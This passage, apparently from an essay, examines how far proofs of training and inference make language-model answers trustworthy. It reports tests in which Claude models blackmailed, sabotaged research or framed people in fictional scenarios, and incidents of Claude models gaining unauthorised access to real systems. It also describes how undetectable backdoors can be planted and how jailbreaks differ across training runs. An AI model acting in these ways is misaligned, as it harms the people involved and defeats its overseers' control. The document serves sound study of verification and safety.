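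The questions were fixed in the certificate before the user drew that sample, so the sample only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each answer is an average of values between 0 and 1 and must be accurate to within 0.01, about 61,000 records are enough for 10,000 questions, and about 84,000 for a million, with 90 per cent confidence. If the check passes, the result is valid for the user's distribution, even if the company trained on data from somewhere else.

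The user saves data but not computation, because rerunning the algorithm takes about as long as the original run. Ngo and Kim also prove a limit on how far any protocol of this kind can reduce the number of questions the verifier must check. Training a language model with a billion weights for 100,000 steps would require a billion averages at every step, so its certificate would contain 100 trillion numbers.

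## From a correctly trained model to a trustworthy answer

Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer arrives with a valid proof of training and a valid proof of inference. To conclude from these proofs that the answer deserves trust, the patient needs five premises:

1. The proofs are sound.
2. The training specification is the one that the patient, or an expert acting for patients, would want.
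3. The training data are good.
4. Training of this kind on good data produces a model that behaves as intended.
5. The answer came from this model.

Cryptography gives its strongest assurance about the origin of the answer, because a shared commitment ties the answer to the certified weights. The soundness of the proofs depends on hard mathematical problems and correct software, both of which experts can examine. A proof can establish signatures and counts for the data, but not whether the records are true. It can also show which specification the company used, but not whether that specification was a wise choice. The proof would be just as valid if the company rewarded its model for keeping patients talking instead of for accuracy.

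A proof of training does not establish the remaining premise, that such training produces the intended behaviour. The relation θ = Train(*S*, *D*, θ₀, seed) fixes the weights but sets no condition on how a model with those weights behaves. The patient's confidence in an answer is still limited by how well this premise holds. If the chance of a false proof is 2⁻¹²⁸ and the model is wrong about one drug interaction in ten, the risk of a wrong answer is still one in ten.

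### False answers from true text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that well-trained models should still be expected to make certain errors, even when trained only on true statements. Researchers call plausible false statements of this kind hallucinations. (The first author is Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, not Yael Kalai.)

The proof compares producing statements with judging them. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge that accepts a statement if its probability is above some threshold. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, and set the threshold at 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of statements in *E*. Then test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half of it false ones picked at random. The result is

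model's error rate ≥ 2 · (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in the training distribution.

If the judge accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes produce it. The judge can also reject valid statements, to which the model has given too little probability. In a calibrated model, most of the missing probability goes to false statements.

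If a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 1/2. The bound then implies that the model must be wrong at least 99.7 per cent of the time, which is consistent with a random guess being wrong 364 times out of 365.

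A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text, but it would then not be the good model of language that pretraining aims for. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

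*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the result, however, finds no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data or follow rules, as arithmetic does. The patient is therefore probably safer asking about two common medicines whose interaction many documents describe than about a rare pair that a single report mentions.

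Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They recommend that the main benchmarks stop penalising uncertainty. A company could write such a scoring rule into its training specification and prove that it had used the rule. Experiments would still be needed to show whether the model then admitted ignorance at the right moments, especially because errors can also arise when a model generates its answer, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes.

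### One recipe, many models

Models trained with different random seeds can do equally well on test data that resemble the training data but differ on other data. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

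They found similar differences in a system for detecting eye disease. Two versions estimated risks almost equally well on images from the four camera types in the training data, but differed clearly on images from a fifth type. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT rated how similar two sentences were. Their ratings agreed with human ones about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions differed widely in how strongly their tendency to associate professions with men or women correlated with the actual share of women in each profession, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

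D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, because many different models solve the training task equally well and the task gives no basis for choosing the one that users need. The specification used in a proof of training, by contrast, fully determines the model because it includes the seed. A company could prove that it trained each of the fifty classifiers correctly, and all fifty proofs would be equally valid.

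The problem persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds, starting from identical weights. On new recordings from the collection used for training, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the first collection did worst. More varied training data reduced the seed's effect on most measures of fairness between groups of speakers, but did not remove it.

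According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a model's starting weights and the order of its training data have about the same influence on how it treats unfamiliar inputs, although neither affects its accuracy on familiar ones.

Some evidence suggests that the pretraining of language models is more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights and finds highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of such models differ. Predictions from different seeds grew closer again late in training only in the larger models. They agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Factual answers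 often depend on rare names and terms, so two models may give answers that have the same grammar but name different drugs.

Rules against seed grinding also stop a careful developer from training five models and keeping the one that performs best on unfamiliar cases. The specification could permit this by naming the five seeds, the test and the rule for choosing the winner. The proof would then have to cover all five runs, which would take about five times as much computation as proving one.

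### How far good training carries

Some developers publish a description of the behaviour they intend. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and acknowledges that their behaviour might not always match. Researchers can then test whether training on examples of good conduct leads to good conduct in other situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran such tests at Anthropic. They gave models a goal in a fictional setting and an opportunity to achieve it by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always declined reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the training responses more often explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to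 about 3 per cent.

Every example in both datasets shows the right action. A filter for misconduct would pass both datasets, and a proof of training would certify both models, though one misbehaved five times as often as the other.

In a third dataset, users described moral dilemmas and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself never faced temptation. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that tempted the AI directly, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, because the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely.

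Training directly on scenarios like those in the test also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, although it lowered the rate measured in the test. A company could therefore train a model to refuse blackmail, prove that it had done so, pass the blackmail test and still release a model that misbehaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

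Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make it behave badly across many unrelated tasks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings from 2025 on this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Even a set of biographical facts can cause it, although each fact is innocuous. If so, a company can't establish that its data are good by checking one record at a time, even with a perfect filter.

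Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a model that had learned the task equally well but was better aligned in general, and found no strong example. They could, however, use a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

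Developers can also make improvements carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Good tests for these problems already existed, and the researchers measured the trained models to find out whether the methods worked.

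An honest developer can still get behaviour it didn't intend. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfiguration had given them internet access during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A valid proof of training for these models would not have ruled out any of this behaviour.

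Researchers are still looking for ways to predict such results from the training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inner workings of its models to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, a question people currently discuss mostly with qualitative arguments.

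For now, the training specification and data are weak evidence of how a model will behave until somebody has tested it. They become stronger evidence once the recipe has a track record. If twenty models trained the same way have behaved well, a proof that a new model came from the same recipe gives some reason to expect that it will too, although models trained with different random seeds can behave differently.

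### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Testing has limits too, especially when the trainer is dishonest. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody with a secret key can trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the firm knows how to alter a few details of any application to make the model approve it.

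"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that such a backdoor can be undetectable. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add one to any classifier, and people who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The result is stronger for two simple types of model, where even an expert who has the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. In these cases the trainer runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

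Against such a trainer, a certificate can achieve what testing cannot. A proof of training rules out a backdoor that somebody adds afterwards, because the altered weights would no longer be the output of the training program. If the trainer may choose the random numbers, however, the stronger attack passes, since the proved relation is true. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three remedies:

- The verifier supplies the randomness.
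- The trainer proves that it sampled the randomness correctly.
- Several servers generate the randomness together, and at least one of them is honest.

With any of these, the trainer can no longer hide a key in the random numbers.

Verified randomness doesn't stop a trainer from hiding a backdoor in the specification or the data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified delegation deals only with a provider who supplies computing power and runs a standard training algorithm. The case is much harder when the provider also contributes the expertise, and they leave it to future work. Customers of language models are nearly always in this harder position, because the provider designs the architecture, selects the data and writes the training program.

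*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor can't have the protection of a cryptographic key if it enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model has then learned from labelled examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender with equally many examples can learn the same by running the same training procedure. Those examples are hard to get when triggers are rare. The theorem also doesn't cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised, or secrets that enter through the training randomness or through direct changes to the weights. A proof of training with verified randomness would rule out the last two.

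The results for simple models don't show whether an attacker could hide an equally undetectable backdoor in a large language model through randomness alone. Even an honest training run can produce a classifier that a tiny change to the input will fool, and proving that the training was honest doesn't remove this weakness.

### When "correct" needs a definition

So far, a trustworthy answer has meant a correct one. Even the patient's question is ambiguous, because "safe" depends on the doses and on how much risk is acceptable. An answer could be correct according to a named edition of a medical guideline but incorrect according to a later one.

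There isn't even a guideline to consult for Kalai's question about the best thing to do against global warming. Somebody could define the right answer as the measure that most members of a named panel of scientists would recommend, or as the one with the lowest estimated cost per tonne of carbon dioxide. These definitions may favour different measures, so a model that is perfect by one definition could be useless by the other. A proof can't settle which definition to use, because that depends on a judgement about what matters.

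Kalai told ACM ByteCast that she likes cryptography because it turns philosophical questions, such as what it means to give no information, into mathematical ones. The definition of zero knowledge answered that question, and she sees trust in language models as another such question.

D'Amour and colleagues use a more modest notion from earlier work, the contract, which is an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a suitable test can refute. People then trust a model to do something specific, such as being equally accurate for all skin types.

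A contract can be useful even if nobody knows the right answer. One type of test changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output changes. If a model recommends a different climate policy for the world after the user mentions owning oil shares, it has broken a reasonable contract, whatever the best policy is. However, a model that gives everyone the same bad advice would pass this test.

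### What certificates contribute

A certificate is worth more to a customer who has more reason to suspect that the company used a different model. Suppose the promised medical model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and a cheaper one that the company might secretly use answers 70 per cent correctly. A patient who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of substitution should expect 89 per cent of the answers to be correct. Proofs of inference raise this to 90 per cent. If the patient thinks the chance of substitution is 50 per cent, the proofs raise the expected accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. They can't raise it further, because the promised model gets the other 10 per cent wrong.

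False claims about training are harder to quantify, but they matter for the same reason. A hospital may choose a model because the company says it trained the model on licensed medical records or used a method that has worked well for others. A proof of training lets the hospital check that the company followed the declared procedure, so its experts can concentrate on whether the procedure and the records are good.

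Certificates also help to assign blame. If a patient is harmed and there is no proof, the company can suggest that a faulty server or an intruder altered the answer, and a dishonest patient can invent one. A valid proof, together with the company's signature on the commitment, rules out both possibilities by showing that the answer came from the certified weights and the recorded input. Investigators can then look for the cause in the specification, the data or the model's behaviour. They can also examine the same weights and, if the company has kept its data, repeat parts of the training with suspect records removed. Lawmakers and courts still decide who is liable for a correctly computed but wrong answer.

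Testing perhaps benefits most from certificates. Suppose an auditor puts 10,000 randomly chosen patients' questions to a model and finds no dangerous answer. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than three in 10,000 such questions. Without a certificate, that result applies only to the copy the auditor tested. If the auditor publishes the result with the commitment to the weights, any customer can check that a certified answer came from the same model.

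Testing an identically trained model would be a poor substitute for testing the model itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the individual pretraining run has far more influence than its data on which attempts to get around a model's safety training succeed.

Even with the commitment, the auditor's result applies only if the hidden instructions, number format and sampling rule are the ones the auditor used and the patients' questions resemble those in the test. If the company connects the model to a search engine after the audit, the figure of three in 10,000 no longer applies, even though every proof can still be valid.

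## Proving a property of the model or of the answer instead

A proof of training certifies how a company made its weights. The patient who asked about two medicines cares more about whether the answer is reliably right. Researchers have therefore also developed proofs that leave out the training steps and certify a property of the finished weights or of a single answer. These proofs don't take more work when the training run is longer, and they don't require anyone to assume that good training leads to good behaviour. But somebody has to define the desired property precisely enough to prove it.

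### Weights close to the best possible

If training a model has one best result, a company can prove that its weights are close to it without showing how it found them. Tan and colleagues call this property optimum vicinity. Their method is for models whose training is a convex optimisation problem, so the loss is shaped like a bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. One example is logistic regression, which Garg and colleagues used in their test.

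The slope of a bowl limits how far away the bottom can be. If the slope changes by at least μ for every unit of distance, then

‖*w* − *w*\*‖ ≤ ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ / μ

where *w* stands for the company's weights, *w*\* for the best weights, and ∇*L*(*w*) for the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset. Take the model with one weight again, and its single record *x* = 1.23, *y* = 3.00. The loss ½(*wx* − *y*)² has μ = *x*², about 1.51. At *w* = 2.40 the gradient is −0.059, so the best weight is at most 0.059 / 1.51 = 0.039 away. (It is 2.439.)

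The prover has to compute this gradient only once, however many steps training took. The proof also makes it nearly pointless for a company to try many seeds in order to bias the model, which was one of Tan and colleagues' reasons for developing it. Every seed leads towards the same optimum, so the company can move the weights only within the proved distance.

Language models have no single best set of weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, gives different weights that compute exactly the same function. Any optimum therefore has a huge number of equivalents, and the weights halfway between two of them usually compute something else. Because the training problem is not convex, a small gradient shows only that the loss is nearly flat around the weights, and the loss there may still be high. Even for a convex problem, the optimum depends on the data, so weights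 close to the optimum for falsified patient records will reproduce the falsification.

### A test chosen after the commitment

A company can also prove how well its model does in a test. *zkLLMPoT* sets out a protocol with four steps:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer fixes the circuit for this measurement and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
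4. The trainer runs the model on these texts and proves the score.

The trainer commits to the weights before it knows the test, so it can't tune them to the test. Freivalds's client picks *r* after receiving *C* for the same reason. The usual score is the loss on the auditor's texts. The auditor can instead ask for the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, as a measure of fairness, or for the loss on one particular text. If that loss is suspiciously low, the model may have memorised the text.

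On an A100, the estimated proving time for a text of 512 tokens was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer has to do this only once per model. The researchers timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, estimated some costs from measurements at other sizes, and added everything up, without timing a complete proof. As with Sable, the proofs cover only an integer copy of the weights.

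An auditor who tests a model on only one kind of text can certify an improvement and miss a decline on other text. In published results that *zkLLMPoT* cites, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 per token, so the typical probability of the correct token rose by a factor of 1.4. On text like that of the original training, the loss rose from 1.19 to 1.63, and the typical probability fell by a factor of about 1.6.

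A broader test helps, but two models can give the same answers to every question in a test and different answers to all others. The soundness theorem limits the chance of a false score only on the auditor's texts. A model that misbehaves on one question in a million would pass a test of 10,000 random questions 99 per cent of the time. Proving 10,000 such scores one after another would take a GPU five to seven days even for the smaller models. The auditor also needs new questions each time, since a trainer that has seen a test can tune its next model to it.

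### Whether a better model was possible

A customer can't judge from a test score alone how good the model could have been. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a buyer who tests a seller's model and finds it 80 per cent accurate. The seller has done excellent work if no model of this kind can do better than 81 per cent, but may have used poor data or stopped training too early if 95 per cent was possible.

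A proof of training wouldn't settle this, so Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, propose to verify the quality of the result directly. The company offers a rule *h*, for example one that decides which patients need treatment, and has to show that

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε

Here *L*(*h*) is the rule's error rate on the buyer's own population, *L*(*H*) is the lowest error rate of any rule in an agreed class *H*, and ε is a small tolerance. The method is called PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning from random examples.

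The buyer can estimate *L*(*h*) by trying the rule on a modest number of random patients. If everyone knows that some rule in the class makes no mistakes, this estimate is enough, however complicated the class is. Otherwise the buyer also needs to know *L*(*H*), which depends on all the rules in the class, and the company can help with this.

Suppose the class consists of rules that treat every patient whose blood value reaches some threshold. The company claims that 6 per cent of patients have a value below 3 but need treatment, and that another 6 per cent have a value of 5 or more but don't need it. Any threshold up to 5 wrongly treats the whole second group, and any threshold above 5 misses the whole first group. Every rule in the class is therefore wrong for at least 6 per cent of patients. The buyer only has to check the two percentages on random patients, without searching for the best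 threshold.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with *d* thresholds side by side. The company supplies *d* such pairs of groups, and the buyer checks them all at once by testing whether random samples fit the claimed table of percentages. Learning a good rule takes a number of samples roughly proportional to *d*, but checking one takes only about √*d*. For a million thresholds, checking takes about a thousandth as many samples as learning, leaving aside constants and logarithms. The guarantee is a little weaker, because the rule's error rate may be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. Learning a rule of that quality without help still takes nearly *d* samples, so the weaker guarantee doesn't explain the saving.

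Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which a prover helps little, because checking takes almost as many random samples as learning. Other researchers have since found protocols for more classes, for example in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects the problem to testing whether data follow a claimed distribution.

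These protocols compare a rule's output with a correct label, such as "treat" or "don't treat". Free text from a language model usually has no such label, and nobody knows the lowest error rate that a transformer of a given size could reach.

### Models that prove their own answers

Even the best model is sometimes wrong, and a patient needs to know whether one particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe a student who gets the answer 42 from a language model that scores 90 per cent on algebra tests. The score is an average and doesn't show whether 42 is right. They propose training the model to prove to a fixed program *V*, the verifier, that each answer is correct.

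Somebody writes *V* by hand for one type of question and proves that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*. The model takes the part of the prover. Its verifiability is

ver(θ) = Pr[*V* accepts the model's answer *y* to the question *x*]

where *x* is a random question of the kind that users ask. A model with a verifiability of at least β is β-self-proving, and it must answer at least a share β − *s* of the questions correctly.

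Soundness holds for every question and every prover, including a model trained to deceive. Verifiability holds only on average, so an honest model may fail to prove some of its correct answers. If *V* rejects, the user can ask again or try another model.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. To prove it, the model supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

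- 1 · 212 + (−1) · 159 = 53
- 53 divides both 212 and 159.

The first check rejects answers that are too small, such as 1, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The second rejects answers that are too large, such as 106, which doesn't divide 159. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so *s* = 0.

The experiments used a small transformer with 6.3 million weights and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate training examples that each contain the input pair, the right answer and a proof that *V* accepts. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own answer and proof, and training adjusts the weights only if *V* accepts. RLVF needs no ready-made proofs, but it can't improve a model that never produces a proof *V* accepts, so it works best after some transcript learning. A third method adds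 the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two numbers in the proof, before each proof in the training data.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

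A model that nearly always gave the correct answer could still often fail to prove it. RLVF helped, but it took four million iterations and more than a month on one GPU. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples was far more efficient. The resulting models also generalized, proving answers for pairs on which the algorithm needs more steps than the training examples contained.

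Sample proofs for other tasks could come from existing protocols. For instance, the honest prover in the layered-circuit protocol is efficient, so a trainer can run it to produce as many accepted proofs as needed. Where proofs are hard to find, the trainer can sometimes generate a proof first and then a question that fits it. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't meet, that the number of examples needed for transcript learning grows at most with the square of the proof's length.

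In these experiments, each task needs its own verifier and its own model. An obvious next step is a single model that can satisfy many verifiers, but someone would still have to write a sound verifier for each type of question. Nobody has one for the claim that two medicines are safe together, because it would need a precise definition of safety and a way to check it by calculation.

### Answers that need no trust in the model

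Mathematicians have verifiers that cover a vast range of questions. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. Amit and colleagues regard AI models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models for one proof system.

Suppose an AI model produces a Lean proof of a long-standing conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepts it. Whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on how the model was trained, how many earlier attempts failed or whether anyone trusts the company that made it. Mathematicians therefore don't need a proof of training or of inference, and the company doesn't have to reveal which model it used. They do have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the kernel works correctly. The first check can take expertise,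 since a small mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

Large calculations can come with certificates too. In *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics*, Kaltofen considers an AI solver that may make mistakes while computing the determinant of a huge matrix, a single number that depends on all the entries. The solver first states its answer. The verifier then picks a random prime, and the solver proves that the answer is correct modulo that prime.

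The order matters here too, because the verifier must pick the prime after the solver claims a determinant. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2. A solver that knew the prime would be 97 could claim 95, which equals −2 modulo 97, but the claim fails if the verifier picks 101 afterwards. Up to logarithmic factors, the proof is about as long as a row of the matrix, and checking it takes little longer than reading the matrix. Kaltofen suggests avoiding live interaction by having AI solvers send parts of their proofs to an online service before receiving random numbers from it. The verifier can check the time stamps later.

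These methods work for questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find. A medical question isn't one of them if checking the answer requires a new clinical trial.

### Compliance with a written rule

Some answers have to obey a rule, even if nobody can prove that they are the best possible. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system attaches a machine-checkable proof of compliance to its answer. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. An answer *y* to a signed input *x* complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1.

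Suppose a tax office charges 20 per cent on income above 10,000 euros. For a signed income of 40,000 euros, the only answer that complies is 6,000 euros. Rules can also involve time. For example, a rule might require a self-driving car to slow to 30 kilometres per hour within two seconds of entering a school zone. Avni and colleagues built demonstrations for tax calculation, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations, using the proof assistant Rocq and logics for statements about time.

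In the tax example, anyone with the data could redo the calculation, so the proposal improves security mainly by leaving a record. Before acting on an answer, the user commits to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, and enters the commitment in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. The user opens the commitment only in an audit. A firm that acted on a bad answer then can't replace it with a better one or deny having relied on it.

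The framework doesn't cover free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs or the correctness of the rule. A medical chatbot could prove that a published table lists no interaction between two medicines, but not that its plain-language explanation matches the table, that the patient named every medicine, or that the table is complete.

### Debates with a human judge

Many questions include steps that only a person can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science means a source that a program can consult for answers it can't compute. The paper aims to settle questions that depend on many human judgements while asking a person for only a few.

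Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 10,000 case reports a particular doctor would judge to describe a harmful interaction between two medicines. The doctor has no time to read them all. One AI system claims that the number is 137 and gives separate counts for the first and second 5,000 reports. A second AI system, which is rewarded for exposing errors, picks a count that it considers wrong. The first system then gives separate counts for each half of those reports, and the two systems repeat this until they disagree about a single report, which takes at most 14 rounds. The doctor reads only that report.

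This is refereed delegation with a doctor as the referee. As with two servers, it fails if both systems collude. It also requires the honest system to predict the doctor's judgement of every report, although the doctor will check only one. In the original proposal for AI debate (Irving et al., 2018), the honest side needed exponentially many steps of simulation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

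Their analysis allows for human judgements that vary by chance, such as those of a doctor who would call a borderline report harmful seven times out of ten. The final answer must then be stable, meaning that a slight change in these probabilities changes it only slightly. The share of harmful reports is stable, but whether the number of harmful reports is odd or even is not, because a single changed judgement would reverse the answer.

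A successful debate shows what the doctor would have concluded after reading everything. If the doctor consistently mistakes a harmless rash for an allergic reaction, the debate reproduces the mistake. On questions of value, the result would likewise depend on whose judgement the protocol consults. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a company might argue that an AI research assistant is safe to use internally, excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it would not cover Kalai's question about the best thing to do about global warming.

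Judges also get tired or reach the limits of their knowledge. In 2025 Zhang and Sedoc analysed exchanges in which a person questions a language model as a verifier questions a prover. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), their guarantees require a person who can confirm valid answers and find errors before reaching a fatigue limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that their analysis assumed independent rounds, so it doesn't cover a judge whose early mistake leads to later ones.

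An AI model that replaces the person doesn't get tired, but it can still make mistakes. *Trust but Verify* uses a fixed language model as the verifier and warns that near the limit of its competence, the model may reject good arguments or accept flawed ones. The paper therefore doesn't claim soundness, and only measures whether the exchange separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trains the verifier. An experiment can show how often such a verifier fails against the provers tested, whereas the verifier for greatest common divisors comes with a proof that no prover can fool it.
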